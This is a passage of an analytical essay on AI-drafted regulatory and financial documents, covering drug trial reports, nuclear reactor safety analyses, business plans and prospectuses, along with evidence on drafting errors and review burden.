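People make the most important choices before NovoScribe starts on a report. They decide which patients to recruit, whether to compare the drug with a placebo or a rival drug, and what result would count as success. They also write a statistical analysis plan, normally before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can pick whichever calculation makes the drug look best. Then they decide what to claim, for instance that the drug helps adults with obesity lose weight or, more ambitiously, that it also prevents heart attacks.

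An LLM that writes up the trial can't easily change any of this. If it turned a weight loss of 12% into 15%, the text would contradict the tables and the trial data, which the company also submits to regulators in a standard format. NSF reviewers have nothing comparable to check a research plan against. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the people who designed the trial and know its results can keep real authority over the application even if they write none of it.

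They keep it only if they still know the results well. MongoDB presents it as a benefit that skilled staff no longer have to compile the data or check that they pasted each number into the right place. That work was tedious, but it also taught some of them what was in the report. A writer at Biogen, an American drug company that uses AI for the same reports, told Craven's conference that its medical writers "essentially still retain ownership of the document". Whether that remains true will depend on which errors they would notice in a draft.

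AI is also starting to play a part in earlier decisions, such as how to design a trial. Deloitte, a consultancy, built a system for AstraZeneca that uses Claude to help research, draft and refine trial protocols. A protocol sets out how a trial will be run, so drafting one is much more like drafting a grant proposal. If the software suggests which patients to exclude or what to measure, and a busy team accepts, it has influenced the evidence. Novo Nordisk has loaded data from many of its past trials into a system called FounData. Healthcare Digital's *Microsoft & Novo Nordisk* describes an AI agent that cuts the analysis of such data from weeks to minutes, so that experts can test more hypotheses.

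### Agents for "the full flow"

Ibrahim Kamstrup-Akkaoui, a vice president at Novo Nordisk, told Pharmaceutical Technology that he expects AI agents to handle "the full flow in our processes" within a couple of years. The aim is to connect the separate tools into one pipeline from trial to approval. Anthropic describes a nearer-term goal of automating the whole common technical document.

This would complete the handover of drafting, one of the seven stages, and then change two others, checking and answering reviewers. Kamstrup-Akkaoui wants people to step in where the AI's output is least certain, and expects them to become managers of agents. This uses their time efficiently if the software can identify which of its output is uncertain. AutoIND's drafts left out the dose analysis with no sign of uncertainty, and a manager who looked only at flagged passages would probably have missed the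 omission.

Novo Nordisk is using AI to find the questions that regulators repeatedly ask it, so that it can improve later submissions. Peer AI, an American start-up, sells more ambitious software that uses regulators' responses to past applications for similar drugs to predict what they will ask about a new one. Companies can then address some of these questions while drafting the application.

If regulators keep asking whether an obesity drug works as well in patients over 65, a company that expects the question can include the analysis from the start, and the regulator gets better evidence sooner. But the company could also learn which wording tends to prevent the question. Software optimized only to reduce questions could recommend either approach, so Drexler's distinction between good advice and advice that gets accepted applies here. Regulators have some protection because they hold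 the trial data and can ask anyway.

The FDA's reviewers may also be reading with AI. In June 2025 the agency launched Elsa, an LLM that helps staff summarise submissions and write reports, and in December it announced plans for agents to support reviews before approval. Some people in the medical-device industry have noted hallucinations in Elsa's output. Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed Elsa, resigned in May 2026, and the agency's chief AI officer has also left. Their departures make the agency's plans less certain, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). In November the agency confirmed that staff may use such tools for reviews in an "assistive capacity", according to *FDA Publishes Update on Use of "Super Intelligence" in Human Foods Program* (National Law Review, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the term that federal agencies must now use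 for AI. If one LLM buries a finding in a long report and another summarises the report for a reviewer, both the company's staff and the reviewer may miss the finding.

Novo Nordisk's most far-reaching plans are for trial design. Kamstrup-Akkaoui told Fattorini, also of Pharmaceutical Technology, that AI should eventually simulate trials before the company runs them, and that lessons from past trials will help design future ones. AI would then help decide what to ask for, the stage over which drug companies have so far kept the most human control. Kamstrup-Akkaoui thinks people will need to stay involved, to some extent, until AI has shown that it makes fewer errors than manual work. That test is sensible for copying numbers into a report, but much less useful for choosing a trial, because a company can avoid every factual error and still study the wrong patients or measure the wrong outcome.

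## Safety documents for nuclear reactors

A drug regulator can check a study report against data from patients who have already taken the drug, but a reactor developer asks for permission before the plant is built. Its safety analysis therefore consists largely of predictions about how the design would behave. Those predictions are useful only if they describe the right reactor, and LLMs have had trouble describing the right one.

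### What the safety analysis has to show

Under the Atomic Energy Act, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a commercial reactor in the United States (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2024). Developers of experimental reactors can seek approval from the Department of Energy (DOE) instead. Both agencies' approval depends on the safety analysis.

The developer has to identify what could go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be, and show that the design keeps the risk acceptably low. If a cooling pump stops, for example, the developer must explain what shuts the reactor down, what removes the heat the fuel keeps producing, and which barriers would contain radioactive material if the cooling failed too. Guerra and Khlaaf, in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, give the NRC's standard as "reasonable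 assurance of adequate protection to public health and safety".

Meeting that standard requires extensive documentation. Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, report that the NRC's review of a small reactor from the company NuScale took more than 250,000 staff hours, roughly a year's work for 125 people, and covered about two million pages. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, puts the cost at $500 million and the duration at seven years. An executive order of May 2025 allows 18 months for such a review.

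Dave also analysed more than 1,200 documents from applications for advanced reactors and found that 95% of the exchanges between the NRC and applicants involved no issue that would have blocked approval. This suggests software could save a lot of time by catching omissions before submission. But some of the NRC's questions may have been necessary even though the answers were satisfactory.

### One chapter from Idaho

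The Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory announced in July 2025 that it would try Microsoft's software for writing reactor safety documents. According to Idaho National Laboratory (2025), the software only assembles text for people to verify and performs no analysis.

Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) published the first detailed results in February 2026 in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, a second report with the same title. The team had the software draft one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis, giving a general description of the plant and site and an overview of the safety case. The chapter covered a hypothetical reactor, a generic gas-cooled design from the laboratory's own reactor centre, at a real test facility. The facility is inside the containment building of an old experimental reactor and has room for reactors producing up to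 20 megawatts of heat.

The team gave the software descriptions of the plant's systems, engineering calculations, hazard evaluations and official guidance. Like NovoScribe, it used retrieval-augmented generation, retrieving chunks of the documents for each section. It had separate agents to coordinate, research, write and review. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, as the LLM because the laboratory's government cloud did not yet offer the GPT-5 models.

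To see how much the model mattered, the team gave two newer chatbots the instructions for one section, on the plant's main structures, and scored all three results from 1 to 5.

| | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Units and technical meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability to sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |
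| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The design documents limit leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a stated test pressure. ChatGPT and Claude gave that figure, but the Microsoft tool wrote 10,500, which appears in none of the sources. ChatGPT left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down automatically when something goes wrong. Claude's perfect score covers only one section, and a full safety analysis has many chapters that are harder to write.

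The team also varied five retrieval settings for the same section, one at a time. Chunk sizes are in tokens, the short pieces of text that an LLM processes.

| Setting | Starting value | Effect of lower values | Effect of higher values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk size | 1,200 tokens | Most technical detail at 600; repetitive at 300, with little on later structures | Repetition, worst at 2,400 |
| Overlap between chunks | 180 tokens | Later structures missing at 0 | Opening repeated near the end at 360 |
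| Neighbouring chunks added | 1 | More generic text at 0 | Smoother text at 2, but with unfilled placeholders |
| Chunks per document | 4 | Generic text at 1 | First-person comments at 6; more detail at 8, but a placeholder for the facility's name |
| Minimum relevance | 80% | Plausible features with no clear source at 20% | Closer to the sources at 100%, but some details lost |

The relevance setting matters most for safety. When the software could use loosely related chunks, it described decontamination facilities and secondary control centres, which many nuclear sites have but which had no clear basis in this site's documents. When it could use only the closest matches, it dropped details such as the wind and snow loads that the structures must withstand. These results are more impressions than measurements, because an LLM's output varies even when the settings stay the same, and the team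 reports repeating runs only for the neighbouring-chunks setting, three times for each value.

### What the safety analysts found

Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the whole chapter from the Microsoft tool. Its obvious faults included leftover prompts, first-person comments and pieces of conversation between the AI agents, which a limit on their exchanges had cut off midway. Several sections described what they should contain instead of supplying it.

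Other faults were harder to spot. The chapter described controlling the reactor with boric acid, which absorbs neutrons in the cooling water of many water-cooled reactors. It also included an emergency core cooling system that the gas-cooled design did not rely on. It gave a thermal power of 600 megawatts, 30 times the test facility's maximum. One reviewer suspected that the software was generalising from larger gas-cooled reactors.

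The chapter also had few numbers and did not clearly classify systems by their importance to safety. This was partly because the reactor was hypothetical and its supporting documents lacked final values for basic parameters such as the shutdown margin, which measures how far a shut-down reactor is from restarting a chain reaction. The software also couldn't read tables or figures, so it missed some parameters that the documents did contain.

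The analysts still thought the draft was a useful start and estimated that it would save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues present it as a further advantage that the people who produced the draft were not nuclear safety specialists. They later call the 50% reduction "demonstrated", but nobody measured it by timing people as they finished the chapter. The estimate is plausible for a mostly descriptive chapter, but it gives little indication of the time saved on chapters that analyse accidents.

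The original plan was more demanding. Experts who had not helped write the test facility's existing DOE-approved safety analysis would compare the AI's version with it and record how long completion took. DOE staff would then conduct a mock review. The February study used a new template with no approved example to compare against, and it describes no mock review.

### Everstar's 208 pages

The Department of Energy (2026) announced a faster result in March 2026. Everstar, a New York start-up, had used its software, Gordian, to convert a preliminary safety analysis for the laboratory's generic gas-cooled reactor into sections equivalent to an NRC licence application. The software produced 208 pages in one day, and DOE says a team typically needs four to six weeks for this work. Gordian also listed information that an NRC application would need but the original analysis lacked.

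At least a preliminary safety case for the reactor therefore existed before Everstar began. Gordian reorganised it for a different regulator, which is useful but much easier than finding out whether a reactor is safe. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* calls the result a "license application", although nobody was applying to build this reactor.

An expert checked the output for accuracy, consistency and missing information, and praised its rigour. In its account, DOE does not say how many errors there were, how the output compared with a human conversion or how long the expert took. It also reports no NRC judgement on whether the text would be acceptable. A scoring system for Gordian's performance was still in development.

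The missing review time could eliminate most or all of the saving. An expert who can check 40 pages a day would finish the 208 pages in about five days, and the whole job would still take much less than four weeks. But if the expert has to trace each claim back to a calculation and manages only ten pages a day, checking alone would take 21 working days.

DOE also said a recent study by the laboratory's reactor centre had highlighted that AI could cut both writing time and regulators' review time by as much as half. That claim appears in almost the same words in the plan for the Idaho study. The study itself produced only the analysts' estimate about writing and no evidence about review time.

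### Why checking takes more expertise than drafting

A person with no nuclear training can delete a leftover prompt, and someone with the source documents and some patience can correct the leak rate. The error about the emergency cooling system is harder to catch, because a sentence about such a system can be well written, technically sound and true of many reactors. The reviewer has to know that this reactor doesn't rely on one. In Idaho, non-specialists could produce the draft, but nuclear safety analysts were needed to find its errors.

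Even people looking for technical faults can miss a possible one. In the comparison of models, Claude's description of the reactor protection system scored full marks. It states that the reactor shuts down when two out of four channels agree, but it lists only three channels, A, B and C. The evaluators quote the passage as an example of technical quality and don't mention the mismatch. There may be a good explanation, such as a fourth channel in another place, but only someone with the design could confirm it.

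A better model doesn't necessarily leave fewer errors in the document a company submits. Suppose an old model makes 100 errors in a chapter and reviewers catch 90 of them, because many are glaring. A new model makes 20, but they are subtle and reviewers catch half. Ten errors remain in both cases. Counting errors in drafts is therefore not enough to show that submissions have improved, although a model that made fewer than ten errors would leave fewer in the submission even if reviewers caught none.

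Another Idaho team, Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, tried to make the errors easier to find. *From Data to Evidence* describes software that drafted 47 sections of a safety report for a real research reactor at Idaho State University in about 90 minutes. The software had to cite a source for each factual claim and insert a marker wherever its source documents didn't cover a required topic. It inserted 201 markers across 28 of the sections. The team argues, fairly, that a human author might have hidden the same gaps behind fluent prose.

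The markers don't help when the software finds the wrong information. In one case, the search returned NRC guidance for other types of reactor, so a section described the fuel as highly enriched uranium when this reactor uses low-enriched uranium. The software flags sentences that don't resemble any of the retrieved text, but it would probably miss a sentence that closely follows the wrong document. The first draft also made six unsupported claims about systems that the reactor doesn't have.

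The team fixed these faults by telling the software which systems were absent and directing its search to the right fuel. The team counted no remaining unsupported claims after a second draft of nine sections. This is encouraging, but people had to supply the missing knowledge. The method works best for a reactor its operators already know well, and a new design may have nobody with comparable experience.

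DOE's next step with Gordian is an AI agent that would check documents against NRC guidance to confirm they are ready to submit. In *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, the blogger fissionstack argues that this plan deserves more attention. The agent could be good at noticing missing topics, but checking a draft against NRC guidance would not show whether the draft describes the right reactor, because the guidance covers what reactors in general need.

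### The dispute over AI-written licensing documents

Guerra and Khlaaf object that people who use AI to draft these documents misunderstand their purpose. In their view, licensing is meant to ensure that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them, and writing the safety analysis is a means to that end. An engineer who has to explain why a valve will close in a power cut may discover that it won't, but may never question it if software has already written a convincing explanation.

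Little is lost if software writes a chapter that describes a finished design, because engineers have already done the reasoning when they designed the plant and calculated how it behaves. This argument is weaker when engineers use the writing to test their reasoning, and it depends on the tool adding nothing of its own. The Idaho tool was supposed only to assemble the laboratory's information, but it added parts of other reactors.

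Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that reviewers tend to trust a machine's output too much, and that a review careful enough to avoid this could take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. They also cite NASA researchers who found no good evidence that LLMs can write sound safety arguments, and who warned that automation may change people's role in a way that "might set the human up to fail".

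Some of this evidence is out of date or doesn't apply well here. The programmers used tools from early 2025. Guerra and Khlaaf, as evidence that LLMs are inaccurate, cite a test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly. That test is a poor guide to how newer models perform when given the engineering documents. Both newer chatbots in the Idaho comparison got full marks for factual correctness. The worry about review time is harder to dismiss, because neither the Idaho study nor the Everstar demonstration measured how long review took.

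A fairly simple trial could compare AI-assisted drafting with writing from scratch. Some analysts would finish an AI draft of a chapter while others wrote the same chapter from the same documents, and independent experts would compare the total hours and remaining errors. Microsoft and the laboratory told the NRC that they intended to measure error rates (Lacich, *AI For Permitting*), but the February study reports scores and comments instead.

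The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for prohibiting the practice. Guerra and Khlaaf also raise security concerns, including the risk that AI companies will hold nuclear data that could help someone build weapons. A ban would address that risk more directly than better proofreading, but it would also rule out harmless uses, such as checking whether two chapters give the same coolant temperature.

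Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at the Idaho laboratory, argues for AI in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026). He says it can get a document 70 to 90% of the way, leaving more time to develop and test safety measures, but the expert has to examine the result and is "ultimately" responsible for it. AI drafting could make reactors safer if the time saved goes into testing. The benefit would be smaller if companies employed fewer analysts instead, or if the last 10 to 30% contained most of the difficult work.

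### The NRC's position

The NRC took part in the Everstar demonstration, according to FedScoop, and has not adopted the ban that critics want. The law still requires applicants to give the agency complete and accurate information, whether a person or an AI drafted the text. The NRC is also adopting AI itself. Its AI plan lists uses that include reviewing licence renewals and requests to raise a plant's power, and its 2026 mission statement describes AI as a way to strengthen the review of complex applications. Nicholas Buggs, its chief enterprise architect, told a symposium in March 2026 that human experts are "always validating" what such tools produce.

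In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences reuse analyses and test data from DOE and military reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency will still review each application independently and that its safety requirements haven't changed. The rule makes conversions like Everstar's more valuable, because more developers will want to turn a DOE analysis into an NRC application.

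It could also let a mistake that DOE missed get past the NRC. National Law Review's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026) summarises draft guidance for this route, which would let NRC staff adjust the depth of their review for parts of a design that DOE has already examined. This avoids repeating work, but the NRC might check those parts less closely. The NRC has also been losing experienced reviewers. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", and that interns and fellows would replace them.

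### Use in real applications by December 2026

Developers are already using AI for real projects, though they disclose little about which documents it writes. Bill Gates, the founder of TerraPower, said in October 2026 that the company was using AI to check its designs and handle paperwork, including NRC permits, for the reactor it is building in Wyoming. Idaho State University's safety report is also for an actual NRC licence, and Mandelli and colleagues say it is being prepared.

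Aalo Atomics, which plans to mass-produce small reactors, has gone furthest with AI drafting, according to its supplier, Microsoft. Microsoft says its software drafts foundational licensing documents for Aalo. It says elsewhere that the software has cut Aalo's permitting process by 92% and saves an estimated $80 million a year. In a presentation to the NRC, Microsoft had estimated a saving of 25 to 75% on the cost of compiling new permitting documents. The two figures may measure different things, but the 92% figure needs independent evidence.

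DOE approved the safety analysis for Aalo's experimental reactor on 30 April 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Licensing of US pilot SMRs advances*. Neither Microsoft's claims nor the news of the approval shows that AI drafted the analysis. If it did, the approval would be the best evidence so far that an AI-drafted safety analysis can satisfy a regulator.

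## Investor pitches, business plans and prospectuses

Unlike a reactor developer, which has to satisfy a regulator's standard, a company raising money has to persuade investors, who can refuse for any reason. Investors rely on three kinds of document. A pitch is a short text or slide deck meant to get the founder a meeting, and investors also read it for signs that the founder understands the business. A business plan describes the problem, the product, the market and the route to customers, so its reasoning has to be sound. A prospectus is the legally required description of a company that is about to sell shares, and its signers can be liable if it misleads. Many of its readers will never meet anyone from the company, so they need it to be true and complete.

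*Ghost Framing Theory* (Nyilasy, 2026) describes how Gary Johnson III, co-founder of a cold-brew coffee company, used ChatGPT to enter a pitch competition with a $35,000 grand prize. Because he was short of time, he wrote the whole application with it and then used it to fit the business plan into ten slides. Nyilasy compares this to political ghostwriting, where the audience credits a politician with somebody else's words.

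### Ten business plans in two versions

The most careful test of whether investors like AI-written plans dates from February 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) started with 309 applications to a European accelerator that gave each start-up it accepted €30,000, office space and advice. From the complete applications in English, they randomly drew five that the accelerator had accepted and five it had rejected.

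Each plan had four main parts, on the problem, the solution, the market and how to reach customers. The team gave GPT-3.5 the founder's account of the problem and had it write the other three. The choice of what to sell, to whom and how therefore came from GPT-3.5, although some founders' problem statements may already have hinted at the solution. According to the trial's registry entry, *AI and strategic decision-making (generation experiment)* (2024), the team had planned to check whether results differed when the problem statement already summarised the solution, but dropped this before the main experiment.

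The team recruited 250 Americans with investing experience, five years on average, and each rated all ten plans. For each plan, the team randomly assigned each person to see either the founder's version or GPT's, without a label. The team had also used an LLM to correct grammar and spelling in the founders' versions, so that GPT's versions could not get higher ratings for those alone.

| Measure | Founders' versions | GPT's effect, all plans | Plans the accelerator rejected | Plans it accepted |
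|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (standard deviations) | | +0.14 | +0.29 | 0 |
| Would accept into the accelerator | 57% | +5 points | +7 points | +3 points |
| Wants an introduction | 51% | +3 points | +8 points | −2 points |
| Likelihood of investing (0 to 100) | 47 | +3 | +6 | −1 |

GPT's advantage came almost entirely from the plans that the accelerator had rejected. Investors scored the founders' own versions of the accepted plans about 0.6 standard deviations above those of the rejected plans, and GPT closed roughly half of that gap. This makes it harder for investors to tell weak applicants from strong ones. GPT may also have found better strategies for the weak applicants, but the ratings can't show whether it did, because nobody ran the businesses.

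The experiment used only ten plans, so even with 2,500 ratings it doesn't show that another ten would give the same result. The raters also had no money at stake. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the results reflect what an early model could do, and current models would probably score higher.

### A survey by a finance company

Clarify Capital, a company that helps businesses get financing, reported a much larger effect in a much weaker study, *GPT-4 Outperforms Humans in Pitch Deck Effectiveness Among Investors and Business Owners* (2023). Of the 250 investors and 250 business owners it surveyed, 80% found GPT-4's decks convincing, while 39% found decks written by people convincing. The company also reported that respondents were three times as likely to invest after reading a GPT-4 deck. Fortune (2023) concluded that founders should reconsider writing their own decks.

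The survey doesn't support that advice. The human decks were real ones that had already raised money, while GPT-4 generated its decks from prompts for each industry. The two sets therefore seem to have described different businesses, and respondents may have been judging the businesses rather than the decks. Csaszar and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two versions of the same plan. Clarify's one-paragraph description of its method omits the prompts, the number of decks and how it picked the human ones. One in five respondents said they would invest $10,000 or more after a GPT-4 pitch, but the survey didn't require them to invest any money.

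The survey was still being cited in March 2026, when Nyilasy described it as an "investment fund study" in which 80% found the AI decks *more* convincing. Clarify's figure was the share who found the AI decks convincing, and respondents could find both kinds of deck convincing.

### Better pitches that reveal less

Investors may also learn less about a founder from a pitch that AI has improved. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments from 2023 that measured this. Entrepreneurs with experience in either retail or education wrote pitches for both sectors, first on their own and then with ChatGPT available for a rewrite. People with investing experience in each sector rated its pitches and estimated the chance that each entrepreneur had worked in that sector. These raters knew which pitches were written with ChatGPT's help. A parallel experiment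 covered job applicants and employers, and the two experiments produced 6,440 evaluations in total.

With ChatGPT, the pitches' average quality rating rose from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5, though a second attempt might have improved them somewhat anyway. Evaluators put the average chance of expertise at 45% in both conditions, so they did not judge ChatGPT users less likely to be experts as a group, but they found it harder to tell which ones were. Cowgill and colleagues estimate that screening errors rose by 4 to 9%, depending on the measure. This is a small effect, and they could not detect any increase on the simplest measure, the average squared gap between estimate and truth.

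Their model shows why AI could also make pitches more informative. The quality of a pitch, *s*, is

*s* = *a* + *e* + *g* + *ε*

where *a* is effort, *e* is expertise, *g* is the boost from AI (zero without it) and *ε* is luck. Investors see *s* but want to know *e*. In the model everyone ends up making the same effort, so only the other terms matter.

Suppose expertise and luck each have a variance of 1. Without AI, the pitch accounts for 1/(1 + 1), or half, of the variation in expertise. If AI adds a boost with a variance of 2 that is unrelated to expertise, the share falls to 1/(1 + 2 + 1), or a quarter, because a good pitch may only mean that the founder is good at prompting. But if experts get much more out of the AI, with a covariance of 1 between expertise and the boost, the share rises to (1 + 1)²/(1 + 2 + 1 + 2), or two-thirds, and investors learn more than they did before AI.

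The experiments produced some evidence of both cases. ChatGPT helped non-experts slightly more overall, but among authors from non-English-speaking countries it helped experts more, and evaluators became better at identifying the experts. This may be because someone who has worked in education for years knows the field's English terms and can tell when ChatGPT has misunderstood, even if their general English is weak.

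*Content vs. Design in Startup Pitch Decks* (2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly 35,000 investors and three online experiments, none of which tested AI. Better design and better substance each made investors spend 35% longer on a deck and more than doubled their positive reactions, but only better substance made them more likely to invest. An LLM that only tidies the slides may therefore get a founder a meeting but no money. The result is less applicable to GPT-3.5's plans in the accelerator experiment, because those also differed in substance.

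Improving a plan's substance may not be enough if only part of the plan gets better. *Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI* (2025) describes how business angels, who invest their own money in young companies, judge a pitch on eight factors and refuse it if any one has a fundamental flaw, however good the rest. If a start-up had an independent 80% chance of passing on each factor, it would pass on all eight 17% of the time. Perfecting one factor with AI would raise that only to 21%.

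### When backers know that AI was involved

Some people take AI involvement as a sign that the founder hasn't done the work. The closest evidence involving real money comes from Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products and creative projects. In August 2023 it began requiring creators to disclose how they use AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared projects that involved AI with other projects, before and after the rule. They estimate that the rule cut the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%, which implies that the average pledge shrank by about a fifth.

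Wang and Liang then ran four online experiments to find out why. When a disclosure described more AI involvement, people thought the creator was less competent. Detailed and credible disclosures reduced the damage, partly by easing suspicions that the creator was hyping AI. Very upbeat disclosures increased those suspicions and made people less willing to pledge.

This is good evidence that disclosing AI use can reduce the money a project raises, but weaker evidence about AI-written pitches. The rule covers AI anywhere in a project, so a backer who dislikes AI-generated art in a board game may not care whether AI wrote the campaign page. Kickstarter backers are also mostly paying for a promised product, not buying part of a company. The evaluators in Cowgill's experiments knew about ChatGPT but did not rate its users as less expert. Perhaps people object less to AI help with the wording than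 to AI in the work itself.

A penalty of this size gives creators a strong reason not to disclose that they used AI. Besides requiring disclosure, Kickstarter bars projects in which AI replaces the creator's creative contribution, whether on the campaign page or in the finished product. Like NIH, it then has to judge how much AI use to allow.

### The last 5% of a prospectus

In January 2025 David Solomon, chief executive of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, said that AI could complete 95% of an S-1 in minutes. The S-1, which includes the prospectus, is the filing a company makes with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the American public. Solomon said the same work used to take six people two weeks (Confino, 2025, *Goldman Sachs CEO says that AI can draft 95% of an IPO*). He added that the last 5% "now matters because the rest is now a commodity."

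Solomon was speaking at a technology conference about what AI could do, not about a filing it had drafted. Goldman declined to comment further. The 95% is more plausible as a share of the words than as a share of the work. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate, "but the parts that count still count". Preparations for a share offering can begin 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Mondaq's *The Public-Company Uplift*, and two weeks is only 3 or 4% of that. Companies spend much of the rest deciding how to account for old contracts, which performance measures to report and what to disclose about dealings with insiders. According to Mondaq's article, AI speeds up research and the preparation of disclosures, but the company's finance leaders still make these decisions.

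Anthropic published seven successive drafts of its 2026 filing, which show in unusual detail what the last 5% can contain. A lawyer who takes companies public compared the drafts in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

The largest change was in who controls the company. In the first draft, a trust that elects most of the board had control. A later draft added a single special share, held jointly by the seven founders, with 50.1% of the vote on everything put to stockholders. If the founders can't agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's. An LLM could write these short clauses in seconds, but someone has to want to hand over a majority of the votes.

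Other changes made the company's claims more modest. It removed a boast about "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". The first draft calculated revenue per employee by annualising current revenue, while the public version used past results. The company also added warnings about its "run-rate revenue", including that the figure counts some customers it later cuts off for breaking its usage policy. The lawyer infers that SEC staff asked for many of these edits, because they resemble comments that other growing companies receive, but the staff's letters were not yet public to confirm this.

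Some of the hardest passages to get right are accurate but could still mislead. Anthropic reported a loss of around $80 billion, but thezvi explains that this was mainly because the company's rising value increased the paper cost of certain notes it had issued. Its operations brought in cash over the same period. A summary that gave only the loss would be correct but would give readers the wrong idea of the business. Emphasis can also be disputed, and thezvi thinks the filing plays down the dangers of AI to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

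The seven drafts show what changed, which no one can see in a grant application, but they don't show who proposed each change. The lawyer credits Anthropic's lawyers with thinking several steps ahead, and admits that the founders' tie-break rule would not have occurred to him. The rule could have come from a partner at a law firm, a founder or an LLM. Whether the founders understood it when they agreed to it matters more for who controls the company than who proposed it.

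### What law firms offer in 2026

By late 2026 law firms were selling something close to what Solomon described. Cooley, which advises many technology companies, worked with OpenAI to build GO Public, a tool for initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. Cooley announced it on 17 September for its own lawyers to use in client work, according to Merken's Reuters column, *Les cabinets d'avocats se disputent les talents du secteur technologique*. Legal Cheek's *Top US law firms back OpenAI's new legal platform* (2026) quotes a Cooley partner as saying that the tool gets lawyers and managers sooner to questions that need "judgment, market experience and strategic thinking". This is Solomon's division of labour, but the partner's claim comes without figures for hours saved or errors found.

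Loeb & Loeb has a narrower tool that collects information and prepares early drafts for special purpose acquisition companies, according to Law360 Pulse's *Loeb & Loeb Rolls Out Proprietary AI Tool For SPAC IPOs*. These shell companies raise money first and then look for a business to buy. They are a sensible place to start because a shell has no products, customers or sales to describe, so more of its prospectus will be standard text.

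Banks have disclosed less. The Stack (2026) reports that Goldman announced a new operating model in late 2025 that Solomon calls "propelled by AI". The phrase is too broad to show which of the bank's work uses AI.

Both law firms' tools draft for lawyers who already know what a prospectus should contain. These lawyers are better placed to assess AI drafts than Johnson, who had to assess ChatGPT's work on his application while learning what the judges wanted. But junior lawyers used to learn what belongs in a prospectus partly by drafting the 95%, and it is unclear how the next generation will learn to recognise a bad one.

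### Meetings, questions and terms

Software may now also be the first to read a pitch or plan. In a survey of 140 private-equity and venture-capital firms that Nyilasy cites, 82% used generative AI to find or screen deals, up from 47% a year earlier. To test how well this might work, Csaszar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score 138 plans from a start-up competition. Its scores correlated with the judges' average at 0.52. On a related measure, its scores agreed with that average more closely than individual judges' scores agreed with one another (0.51 against 0.25), but this comparison favours the software because averaging removes much of the noise in the judges' scores.

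A founder can use the same kind of model to revise a draft until it scores well, as FundingClaw does with grant proposals. If the investor's model scores plans in a similar way, the plan may get through the first round before anyone on either side has thought hard about it.

A person usually gets involved after that, because few investors will put a large sum into a start-up on the basis of documents alone. A meeting tests a founder much as UKRI's interviews test applicants. Each question can depend on the last answer, whereas the questions on an application form are fixed in advance. Suppose a coffee company's plan promises 1,000 subscribers, each of whom brings in $10 a month before marketing and costs $60 to recruit. An investor asks how long a subscriber stays. A founder who understands the business knows that the company loses money on anyone who stays less than six months. A founder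 who only approved the plan may give a number without seeing why it matters, and the investor's next question will expose that.

Founders can rehearse with an LLM, but this undermines a meeting less than it might seem, because someone who practises until they can answer unexpected questions about their margins has learned something about them. The larger weakness is investors' judgement. Cowgill and colleagues point to decades of research in which employers and investors were rather bad at spotting talent, and charm also helps founders in a meeting.

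Investors seem to want more than the text of a pitch when they know AI helped write it. In Cowgill's experiments, the amount that evaluators would pay for an outside check rose from about $37 to $39 when the author had used ChatGPT. For a start-up, the check was a study of what potential customers thought of the idea. The experiments measured demand for such checks, but not whether a study or a meeting would have corrected the evaluators' mistakes.

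Negotiating terms also tests whether founders know what they want. Suppose one investor offers $1 million for 20% of a company, and another offers $1 million for only 10% but will take the first $2 million from any sale if that is worth more than its 10%. The second offer values the company twice as highly, yet it leaves the founders with less money from any sale below $10 million. An LLM can calculate this instantly, but it can't determine whether the founders would accept a quick sale for $5 million or would rather risk everything on a bigger one. If they haven't decided, they will tend to accept whatever the model or the investor recommends, and may not understand what they agreed to until someone offers to buy the company.

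In a public offering, the company's managers meet large investors and answer their questions, but most buyers never meet them and have only the prospectus. SEC staff and auditors ask some questions on these buyers' behalf. They can make a company explain or withdraw a claim, as apparently happened with Anthropic's boast about adoption, but the SEC does not judge whether the shares are a good investment.

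## What a signature commits the signer to

Investors who have only the prospectus to go on can at least sue the people who signed it if it is false. People who sign grant proposals, drug applications and reactor safety documents can also face penalties, but the rules differ on who is liable, for what, and how careless or dishonest they must have been. Judges have applied such rules to AI-written text most often in court filings, where opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for mistakes.

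### Rule 11 and the duty to check

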